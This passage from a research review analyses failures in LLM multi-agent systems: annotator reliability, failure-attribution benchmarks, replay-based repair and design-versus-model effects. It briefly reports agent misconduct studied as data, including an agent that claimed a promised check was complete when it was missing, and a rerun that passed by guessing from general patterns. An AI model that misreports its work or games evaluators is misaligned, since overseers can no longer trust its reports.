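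Stronger models don't remove the problem either. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 for the related task of finding the step where each of 1,496 failures began. All three models agreed on 766 failures, about half, and 384 went to manual review.

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same final answers, along with the correct answers and one list of failure types. In one run, a system replied that it couldn't answer because its tools could not find a politician's country. One judge classified this as an empty prediction and another as a wrong fact. The list also had a type for missing or underspecified output, which would have fitted at least as well. So the disagreement may be due partly to overlapping definitions, as with the phone-agent trace in MAST.

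The judges in this test also had too little information. Exceptions and timeouts appeared in the system's own records but were hard to recognise from the final answer. In an extreme case, agents could produce the right answer, review it in an endless loop and never submit it, and a judge could mistake the run for a success. MAST's annotator avoids this particular weakness because it reads the whole trace.

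It is harder to find out what an annotator has missed. Huang, Narechania and Sinha had Gemini 3.1 Pro look for local errors in 1,828 traces, and two people checked its work on 45 of them. Of the 73 errors they both reviewed, both accepted 64, and there was none that both rejected. But the reviewers also found 21 errors that the model had missed, and only five of these had been noticed by both independently. People readily confirm an error that someone points out, so checking existing labels will usually give better-looking results than searching for missing ones.

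Human and model labels can still agree well when the categories are clear. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, kappa between a human and a language model was 0.72 for failures from research papers and 0.81 for failures from GitHub. The paper reports these values separately from agreement between humans, which matters because a human who used the model's suggestions may share its mistakes.

### What a label says about the outcome

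Even a correctly labeled flaw may have little to do with why a run failed. Cemri and colleagues compared the labels of successful and failed runs and found verification flaws in both. Withholding information and failing to recognize when to stop appeared almost only in failed runs, which suggests these two flaws are more likely to make a run fail.

But the published percentages fit a comparison of 60 runs, with 10 successes and 20 failures in one group and 12 successes and 18 failures in the other. The failure rates in these groups match those of ChatDev and MetaGPT on ProgramDev, so the comparison probably covers only those two systems. If so, the percentage for withheld information represents two runs, and the percentage for not knowing when to stop represents four.

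These runs are too few to support the conclusion. Since 38 of the 60 runs failed, two runs picked at random would both be failures 40% of the time, and four would all be failures 15% of the time. The annotator, o1, also makes mistakes. At its false-alarm rate of 2.8%, it would wrongly mark a failure mode in one or two of 60 runs even if that failure never occurred, about as often as it marked withheld information.

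Much more evidence shows that successful runs contain errors, as successful debates do. Huang and colleagues found at least one local error in 54.3% of 258 successful runs and 75.2% of 1,570 failed ones. A local error is one that does not decide the outcome on its own, so a failed run without one could still contain an error that caused the failure by itself. More than half of the runs come from the MAST collection, though the error categories are new.

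Failed runs averaged 1.8 of these errors, about twice the 0.9 in successful runs. Part of the gap comes from HyperAgent, whose 223 runs all failed and averaged 3.5 errors each. Without those runs, the average for failed runs falls to 1.5.

Errors that no agent repaired or worked around, and that carried into later steps, unexpectedly made up a larger share of the errors in successful runs (23%) than in failed ones (17%). An annotator who sees an uncorrected error in a trace therefore can't conclude that it spoiled the result.

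## Can the agent or step that caused a failure be identified?

When a run fails without researchers inserting an error, the best methods identify the responsible agent about two-thirds of the time and the step where the run went wrong between a quarter and half of the time. These scores measure only agreement with people who read the traces. A stronger test is to change the suspected step and let the run continue. In multi-agent systems, this has so far made only a minority of failed runs succeed.

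Knowing the failure mode does little to identify the agent that caused the failure. In the Gomoku example, a label such as "incomplete verification" points to the tester, even if the root cause lies with the programmer or the planner.

Researchers therefore study the separate task of failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. The agent is easier to identify, if only because there are fewer candidates. In a run with four agents and 27 steps, a random guess is right 25% of the time for the agent and less than 4% of the time for the step. Knowing the agent is also less useful to a developer than knowing the step, since one agent may act ten times in a run.

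### How Who&When defined the decisive error

Much of the work on attribution uses the definition from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. Take a failed run, replace one agent's action at one step with a correct one, and leave everything before it unchanged. If the run would then succeed, that step is a decisive error. A run can have several, so *ReCast*, which follows Who&When, defines the root cause as the first of them:

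root cause = the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success

Suppose that the Gomoku tester could send work back to the programmer, and that correcting any one of the specification, the win check or the test would have made the run succeed. All three errors are then decisive, and under the definition the planner's error in the specification counts as the cause because it came first.

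For Who&When, experts read the logs of 184 failed runs and applied this definition to each. An algorithm had assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and people had designed it in the other 58. The researchers then tried three ways of asking a language model to make the same judgment. They showed it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or used a binary search, in which the model repeatedly judged which half of the log contained the error.

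The best method named the right agent in about half of the runs but the right step much less often. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original step scores as 25.5% for automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for hand-designed ones. The paper compares these scores with those of rules that don't use the log. Always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time for the automatically assembled teams. For the hand-designed teams, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, which is more often than the language model.

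### Current scores

*AgenTracer* (2025) improved on those scores with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on automatically labelled runs. The labels came from replaying failed runs with changes and from deliberately inserting errors. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%, when the accuracy of reasoning models was generally below 10%. Its feedback also improved the results of MetaGPT and another system by 4.8% to 14.2%.

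Two newer benchmarks are TraceElephant, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, and *Who&When Pro*, whose failures come from errors that researchers inserted. The best step scores depend heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Failures | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled by an algorithm | 126, natural | 52% |
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | 58, natural | 28% |
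| TraceElephant | 220, natural | 33% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | 6,257, inserted | 91% |

The two Who&When figures are the best published results in Naagarajan and Streif's October 2026 comparison. They may already be slightly low, because *ReCast*, from the same month, reports gains of 5.65 and 9.19 points over the best competing method in its own tests.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant because Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. By their count, a developer can't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures without these inputs. TraceElephant includes them for 220 failed runs of Magentic-One, the single-agent SWE-Agent, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task.

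With the full record, a language model that could search the trace named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun the system from suspected steps raised the step score to 33.3% but hardly changed the agent score (66.7%). In all these tests, the model had the correct answer to the task. Developers often don't have that answer, and without it the best scores were about 61% for agents and 28% for steps.

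*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 91% on Who&When Pro with a simple classifier trained on the words and short strings of letters in each step. That score is a poor guide to performance on natural failures, because the failures in Who&When Pro were artificial. The researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserted an error, so they knew the cause. On TraceElephant's natural failures, the same method found the right step only 27% of the time.

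Part of this gap arises because Who&When Pro runs average about six candidate steps, against 27 in TraceElephant, and because the classifier had far more labelled examples to learn from. But inserted errors also seem to stand out from the surrounding text, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies such surface cues in Who&When Pro. It also tests a classifier that reads one turn at a time on AFTraj, a benchmark with both inserted and natural failures. The classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. Scores on natural failures are therefore a better guide to what a developer can expect.

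In some failed runs, no step makes success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs of a single agent that serves simulated customers, looking for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. They found one in 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, the agent did not finish a task that was still possible, and the researchers by convention labelled the point where it gave up. On three sets of such runs, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. The replay test is stricter than the Who&When definition, under which the last step could count as a decisive error because the agent could have carried on.

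Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, used a system's communication structure to help identify its failures. They sort systems into four types: layered pipelines, teams around a central agent, groups of equals, and teams that share a pool of messages. In 851 MAST traces, withheld and ignored information was typical of pipelines, while faulty verification was typical of teams with a central agent. The researchers told a small model which structure a system had and how often each failure mode occurs in that structure. This raised the model's F1 score, averaged over MAST's fourteen modes, from 0.173 to 0.350. A larger model improved only from 0.372 to 0.399.

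This method identifies failure modes but not the agent or step responsible. Some of the gain may come from imitating how MAST's annotator assigns labels, because the test uses MAST's original labels. Information about how often each label occurs can help a model match those labels more closely without improving its analysis of the run.

### When several causes are defensible

Scoring a method by its step accuracy assumes that each run has one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave three experts 289 runs of Magentic-One and Captain-Agent and asked them to mark every step that led to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one.

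Some of this disagreement comes from analysts having different ideas of what makes a good plan. In an example from the study, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start with code, so they place the failure at different steps.

The rules for assigning blame also differ. Who&When blames the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if catching the error was its job and the run could still have recovered. In the Gomoku run, the planner is to blame under the first rule and the tester under the second. A method trained on one benchmark could therefore do badly on the other even if it read every run correctly. Annotators agree more often when they share a rule, as TraceElephant's did. Before discussing their answers, they reached 0.72 on agents and 0.64 on steps, on a measure similar to kappa.

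Scoring against a single answer can make this disagreement look like incompetence. Suppose three experts each defend a different step and the benchmark accepts only one of those steps. A model that chooses either of the other two scores zero, as would the expert who defended that step.

In and colleagues instead score how closely a model's ranking of the steps matches the experts' ranking. They rank each step by how many experts marked it, then run the model three times and rank each step by how many of its three answers included it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the steps that all the experts marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed system, compared with 0.13 for random guesses. On the automatically assembled teams, whose runs averaged 8 steps instead of 33, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guesses.

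The researchers conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from its assumption of a single cause, not from weak models. Their objection to single-answer scoring is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. A ranking score and an accuracy are on different scales, so comparing them can't show how much of the earlier shortfall was due to the labels. A score of 0.44 on the longer runs also leaves a lot of room for improvement. And a step that only one expert marked could be a second legitimate cause or that expert's mistake. To find out which, someone has to correct the step and see what happens.

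### Replaying a failed run

Luan and colleagues did this with the 536 failed runs in SymFail: 171 from AG2, 184 from CrewAI and 181 from Magentic-One. All three systems ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The method works as follows:

1. **Record the run.** Software stores every request to the model or a tool, the reply, the order of events and which events depend on which.
2. **Choose a point to change.**
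3. **Replay the run up to that point.** The system restarts from the same initial state. Whenever an agent calls the model or a tool, the software checks that the request matches the recorded one and returns the recorded reply. If the request doesn't match, the replay stops.
4. **Make the change.** In the repair experiment, this is an instruction to the agent.
5. **Let the rest run live.** The model and tools respond afresh, and the benchmark's own evaluator judges the result.

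Everything before the change is the same as in the failed run, so a different outcome could come from chance in the later steps but not in the earlier ones.

Luan and colleagues first used the method without a correction to see whether the failures would recur. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time, while replay up to the failed step reproduced it 80.78% of the time. The failure recurred in all three attempts in 41.42% of cases with full reruns and 52.43% with replay. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, so these figures contain some error. In a check of 72 of its judgements, five were wrong and three were uncertain.

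Replay falls well short of 100% because the failed step and everything after it run live. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered normally in the original run but refused the request during replay because it had received too many requests. In 71% of cases, only two or three recorded events came before the failed step, so replay could hold little fixed. Replay beat a plain rerun by about 10 percentage points in those cases and by about 26 when it could reuse at least nine events.

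In the repair experiment, fixed rules and a language-model judge checked each completed step for signs of the four failure categories in the dataset. When the judge's suspicion score passed a threshold, the software paused the run, rebuilt it up to that point and gave the agent an instruction suited to the problem. For example, it asked an agent that was repeating itself to take an action that would make progress.

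Luan and colleagues compared this with repairs at other points and with complete reruns:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Runs repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 | 20.15% |
| Plain rerun of the whole task | 3 | 37 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the system reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 23 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 20 | 3.73% |
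| Replay with a repair attempt at a random step | 1 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Replay with a repair attempt at the last step | 1 | 7 | 1.31% |

The targeted instruction worked best in all three systems, repairing 16% of the failures in AG2, 25% in CrewAI and 19% in Magentic-One. Reflection and criticism worked less well than simply trying again, which suggests that the few successful reruns succeeded more by chance than because of the advice.

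A rerun can succeed without fixing the original problem. In one task, CrewAI had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but it could not extract the observations from the web pages. On a plain rerun, it answered 30% and stated that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the evaluator accepted the answer. Successful runs can also fail when repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

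### What a repair says about the cause

The comparison with random steps is the best evidence that the targeted instructions made a difference. If about 4% of runs would have succeeded after a repair attempt at any point, luck explains roughly a fifth of the 108 repairs. The others depended on where the instruction was inserted, what it said, or both. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the repair attempts at random steps also lacked advice based on the symptoms. Replaying the run from the same suspicious step without any instruction would be another useful control.

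*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used a control of this kind for a single agent that does office work for a simulated online shop. A language model reads a failed run and chooses one step and a replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, substitutes the replacement action and lets the agent continue from there, five times. It then does the same with the original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The control is needed because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the software restarted runs at random steps without any correction.

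The 62 failures in this test had recurred when the agent retried the task. The best of 13 current models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though no two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. These results show that one well-chosen action can often rescue a failed run, but not how well the same models would trace a fault through handoffs between agents.

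They also support the objection that a failure can have several causes. In one run, the agent had to calculate a customer's compensation for late deliveries and send an email about it, but the email was missing or incomplete. Seven models replaced the email, and the run then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once out of five with the original. Two others intervened nine steps earlier by making the agent look up an order, and the run then succeeded three times out of five, compared with none without the change. Under the Who&When definition, the earlier step would more likely be the root cause, but intervening at the later one worked better.

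Agreeing with other models about the cause of a failure is therefore different from being able to repair the run. If Canale and Soulis had scored models by how often each picked the same step as most of the others, GPT-6 Astra would have come first. It came eighth in repairs, although the differences were too small to rank the models reliably.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides blame among steps when errors interact. It reruns a single step, measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, and assigns blame using the Shapley value. This game-theory method averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be corrected. If correcting either the Gomoku specification or the test would save the run, each receives half the blame. The validation so far covers only synthetic cases with known answers.

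The 428 runs that the targeted instruction did not repair are harder to interpret. The judge may have picked the wrong step or given poor advice about the right one. The model may have been too weak to follow good advice, or a later error may have caused the run to fail. In cases like the Chicago task, the agents may have had no way to get the information they needed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to try several corrections at the same step and repeat them with a stronger model.

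## How much failure comes from system design, and how much from the model?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change either the model or the arrangement of the agents and keep the other fixed. In the only published set of runs that varies both, changing the model made a larger difference to the number of failure labels, but some failure modes became rare only when both changed. Compared with a single agent on the same model, a team of agents can halve the success rate or raise it by 80%, depending on the task.

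### The argument from human organisations

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to remove all the failures in MAST. This is a more cautious claim than saying that design causes most failures. They accept that some failures come from the limits of current models, such as made-up facts and poor instruction-following. They also doubt that better message formats will be enough to fix failures between agents, and suggest training models to work out what other agents need to know.

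They argue mainly by analogy with organisations of capable people, which can still fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed. They cite Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about accidents in high-risk technologies, to support this. They also cite research on high-reliability organisations as evidence that good design principles can prevent such failures.

The analogy makes the conjecture plausible by showing that able members don't guarantee a successful organisation. It can't show how many of the failures in the traces came from poor organisation. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so his book gives little support to the hope that better organisation would prevent them. The analogy also assumes able members, and some of the agents in MAST's runs may not have been able. If none of a company's programmers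 could have written a good chess program, it makes little sense to blame the company's structure for a bad one.

People also form organisations partly because no one person has the time or knowledge to do all the work. Agents that run on the same base model share the same knowledge, so a developer can give the whole task to one agent, an option most company directors lack.

The category shares can't settle the question either. "System design issues" make up 44.2% of MAST's labels, but they include disobeyed instructions, which may be the model's fault. Cemri and colleagues also say they focused on failure patterns that better design, coordination or checking could reduce, so their list would contain many design problems whether or not design is the main cause of failure.

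Other researchers have read the shares as causes anyway. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) attributes 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the base model. The figure matches the sum of the first two categories in the April 2025 version of MAST (41.8% and 36.9%). Those categories include ignored instructions and actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning, so the 79% claim means that none of these failures count as limits of the model.

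Cemri and colleagues provide better evidence for the design side. They raised ChatDev's success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points by redesigning the system while keeping the same model. This shows that design was one cause of the failures, but it doesn't rule out the model as another. In the Gomoku example, the developer could tell the tester to try diagonal lines, or use a model that tries them without being told. If either change would have saved the run, showing that one works doesn't show that the other would fail.

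### Two models in two frameworks

The 400 MAST runs with CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B allow a fairer comparison, because Cemri and colleagues used each model in both ChatDev and MetaGPT and collected 100 traces for each combination. The table shows the total number of failure labels in each group of 100 traces.

| | CodeLlama in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT | Qwen in ChatDev | Qwen in MetaGPT |
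|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 361 | 304 | 230 | 51 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 279 | 139 | 34 | 32 |
| Task verification | 161 | 137 | 29 | 130 |
| All labels | 801 | 580 | 293 | 213 |
| Labels per trace | 8.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

At face value, the model matters more than the framework. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen cuts the number of labels by a factor of 2.7 in both frameworks, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT cuts it by a factor of only 1.4 with both models.

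But these ratios depend heavily on which models and frameworks the researchers picked. The Qwen model is a year newer than CodeLlama and has more than four times as many parameters, while ChatDev and MetaGPT are both simulated software companies. Comparing two similar models in two very different frameworks could easily reverse the result.

In MetaGPT, runs with GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design failure labels than runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-4o in both frameworks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer labels than ChatDev for system design and misalignment, so the framework made the larger difference here. But MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification labels as ChatDev.

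The categories in the table also don't behave as their names suggest. In MetaGPT, a better model cut "system design" labels from 304 to 51 without any change to the design, while verification labels hardly changed. In ChatDev, misalignment labels fell most in absolute terms, followed by verification labels, and most system-design labels remained.

### Failure modes that respond only when both change

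The counts for individual failure modes differ even more between the two models. The next table gives the number of traces, out of 100, in which the annotator marked each failure mode. The arrow shows the change from CodeLlama to Qwen.

| Failure mode | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 97 → 96 | 99 → 35 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 → 94 | 76 → 3 |
| Disobeyed task specification | 76 → 35 | 94 → 12 |
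| Disobeyed role specification | 45 → 4 | 12 → 1 |
| Loss of conversation history | 46 → 1 | 23 → 0 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 93 → 20 | 18 → 16 |
| Premature termination | 25 → 1 | 26 → 47 |
| No or incomplete verification | 67 → 16 | 55 → 51 |

Disobeyed roles and lost history almost disappear with the better model, although MAST classes both as system design failures. History may be lost less often because the framework has to cut less from the record when the model can take in more text.

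Changing the model hardly affects how often ChatDev repeats steps or fails to recognize when to stop, but it strongly affects both failures in MetaGPT. One likely reason is that ChatDev's agents talk back and forth until they agree, whereas a MetaGPT agent finishes once it has produced its document. However, CodeLlama repeated steps in 99 of 100 MetaGPT traces, so MetaGPT's design seems to have helped only the model that was good enough to follow it.

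Step repetition shows why nobody can divide the blame neatly. Between CodeLlama in ChatDev and Qwen in MetaGPT, the number of traces with repetition falls by 62, from 97 to 35. Suppose a developer changes the model first:

- The new model removes repetition from 1 trace (97 to 96).
- The new framework then removes it from 61 (96 to 35).

If the developer changes the framework first, the result is very different:

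- The new framework adds repetition to 2 traces (97 to 99).
- The new model then removes it from 64 (99 to 35).

Almost all of this improvement comes with whichever change is made last, because neither change achieves anything without the other. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share is due to design. The question can be answered for lost history, because the better model alone removes that failure from 45 of the 46 ChatDev traces.

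A better model can also leave a framework with a different problem. With Qwen, ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 traces and stopped too early in 1, while MetaGPT's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 3 and stopped too early in 47. Incomplete checking became much rarer in ChatDev when Qwen replaced CodeLlama, but stayed at about half of all traces in MetaGPT. Perhaps Qwen could use ChatDev's separate review and testing phases and CodeLlama could not.

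These counts don't show how often a failure mode occurred within a trace, so step repetition in ChatDev could have become much less frequent even though its counts, 97 and 96, are nearly the same. The published counts also come without success rates, so they don't show how many more programs worked.

### The same model alone and in a pair

Success rates are a more direct test. If one agent can complete a task but a team using the same model cannot, the model is capable of the task and something about the teamwork caused the failure.

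*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 652 programming tasks from twelve open-source projects. Each task is to add two new features to the same piece of software. In the paired version, two agents each implement one feature in their own copy of the code, and they can message each other at any time. The benchmark's software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent implements both features.

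With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Across all five models tested, the average drop was 30%. The drop was small for the weakest model, which did badly even alone. This fits the pattern in the MAST counts, because the losses from coordination are hard to see when a model can't do the work alone.

A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the drop. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take twice as many as a single agent, and Khatua and colleagues saw no gain from raising the limit. The features were also small, averaging 52 changed lines of code. But the reference solutions for the two features conflicted in 77% of the tasks, so agents that ignored each other were likely to make conflicting changes.

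The researchers read 50 failed traces to find out what had gone wrong and assigned one cause to each:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent knew what its partner was doing but acted as if it were not happening. In one run, an agent heard where its partner would insert a piece of code and still wrote its own part as if that code would not exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. In one run, it announced a check at particular lines and later reported the work as complete, but the check was missing from the merged code.
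- **Communication (26%).** Agents did not exchange what they needed to decide. In one run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. Pairs that could communicate had fewer merge conflicts than pairs that could not, but they did not succeed significantly more often. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on how the two features should work together. One pair avoided overlapping edits but never discussed the values their code was supposed to use.

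Khatua and colleagues conclude that current models lack social intelligence, and that imposing strict workflows on them only hides the problem. This is almost the opposite of the design-first argument, although it starts from the same kind of failure. A supporter of that argument could reply that the agents failed because the experiment kept them in separate copies of the code, where neither could verify the other's claims. If they had shared one copy, the agent waiting for the promised check could have seen that it was missing.

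Both readings fit the results. These models did worse when the task was split between two agents than when one agent did all of it. The experiment didn't vary the workspace, so it doesn't show whether better teamwork skills or a shared workspace would help more. Some of the gap also comes from splitting the information, because the solo agent saw both feature descriptions while each member of a pair saw only one.

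In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall would be expected if each extra agent also added a feature. If features fail independently, a 68.6% success rate with two features implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% with three features and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, so the larger teams probably also had more trouble coordinating.

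### When a team does better

Teamwork is hard when two programmers edit the same files. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and nine models, with the same tools and prompts. In an independent team, agents work alone and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchanges between agents.

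| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent: financial research | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench: office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
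| PlanCraft: crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +81% in finance means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all the teams and benchmarks, the change was −0.3%.

The traces help explain the extremes. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although every agent could already see the inventory. In financial research, agents could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The models were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how well the division of work suited the task.

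Kim and colleagues also find that adding agents tends to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two benchmarks they added later. Their claim that it is the best-supported result is doubtful. The regression term for whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves was no longer significant after they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's success rate itself remained significant, but this shows only that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does better. Workbench is also an exception to the threshold, since its best team improved on a single agent that already succeeded more than 60% of the time.

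The effect of a better model also depends on where a developer puts it. In a test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator.

### How errors spread in different arrangements

In the same study, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They attribute the low figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator, which can check the agents' work before combining it.

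These numbers are easy to misread. They are estimates, based on the text of the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures create. They do not mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often. A simpler measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of team to single-agent failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply a lower ratio for most teams. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time and the independent teams 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18, while the ratios for the other three arrangements were within about 3% of 1. In their regression, the larger amplification figures also had no significant effect on success once they controlled for other features of the teams.

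The arrangement of agents changed how often different errors occurred. Agents lost track of earlier information at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams but only 8.3% in centralised ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom. An orchestrator can therefore reduce one kind of failure, but adding channels between agents can increase another.

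A central agent can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes the spread with a model like those used for epidemics. An error initially grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where β is how easily the error passes from one agent to another, δ is how readily agents recover from it, and ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. In its experiments, errors quickly reached most agents in systems with a hub or many connections, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but both results could hold. An orchestrator that checks its workers can stop their errors, but if it accepts an error or makes one itself, it passes that error on to everyone.

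### Comparisons with equal resources

A team can beat a single agent just because it uses more computing power or sees more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to control for information by giving five arrangements of the same Claude model the same tools and prompt template on 100 prediction-market questions. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. With only 100 questions, this doesn't show that the arrangements were equally good. They also still differed in how much total computing power they used.

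Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations, but single agents averaged 7 turns and teams averaged 11 to 44. They also say they matched the number of reasoning tokens (pieces of text the model generates while thinking), which is hard to reconcile with their statement that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same total budget of thinking tokens for questions that require combining several facts. Except at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% accuracy across all the models and datasets, compared with 38.0% for the best kind of team. With 100 tokens,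 the single agent averaged 29.0% and the best kind of team 37.0%, but that budget was too small for useful reasoning.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can leave out facts but can't add any that were not in the original material. An agent that makes perfect use of the full material therefore does at least as well as one that sees only the messages. Real models do not make perfect use of long or cluttered material, so a team that filters it well can still win.

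Even here, the budgets were not always equal in practice. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, two kinds of team scored 66% on one dataset, and the single agent scored 60%. But the single agent tended to stop thinking well before its limit, while a team made several calls and so produced more visible reasoning.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies, including these two, to see what happens when the single agent also gets more resources. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the baseline combined several independent answers. Across all comparisons with such baselines or with a shared resource limit, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. With a shared limit alone, the difference was 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent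 systems, so these averages can't be taken as typical of the whole literature.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested what happens when agents start with different information. Five agents running on a small Llama model had to choose one of four candidates. Each agent saw all four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, but only two of the six that favoured the right one. After debating, the agents chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, which is worse than guessing. One agent with all ten criteria was right in 92.5% of cases and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Since the model could solve the problem when it had all the evidence, dividing the evidence caused most of the loss. But the agents were free to share what they knew, and all five mentioned every criterion they had seen in only 6% of cases.

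## How much can be repaired while the model stays the same?

In most published tests, repairing a system without changing its model removed about a tenth to a half of its failures. In the largest test, repairs removed nearly two thirds, with the help of checks designed for particular kinds of task. Several of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

Tests like these are the most direct evidence that a system's design causes failures, because if a redesigned system succeeds more often with the same model, the old design caused some of the failures. A failed repair is less informative, since the model may be too weak or the developer may have chosen the wrong repair.

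The systems start from very different success rates, so it helps to convert each gain into the share of failures removed:

share removed = (old failure rate − new failure rate) / old failure rate

A rise from 90% to 95% success removes half of the failures, while a rise from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth.

### Roles, prompts and the right to end a run

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev. First they rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation and the tester had to look for edge cases specific to the task. Then they replaced the single pass through ChatDev's phases with a loop that ran until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review, or until the loop reached its limit.

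| Version of ChatDev | 32 small programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% (8 programs) | 89.6% |
| New role instructions | 34.4% (11 programs) | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 40.6% (13 programs) | 91.5% |

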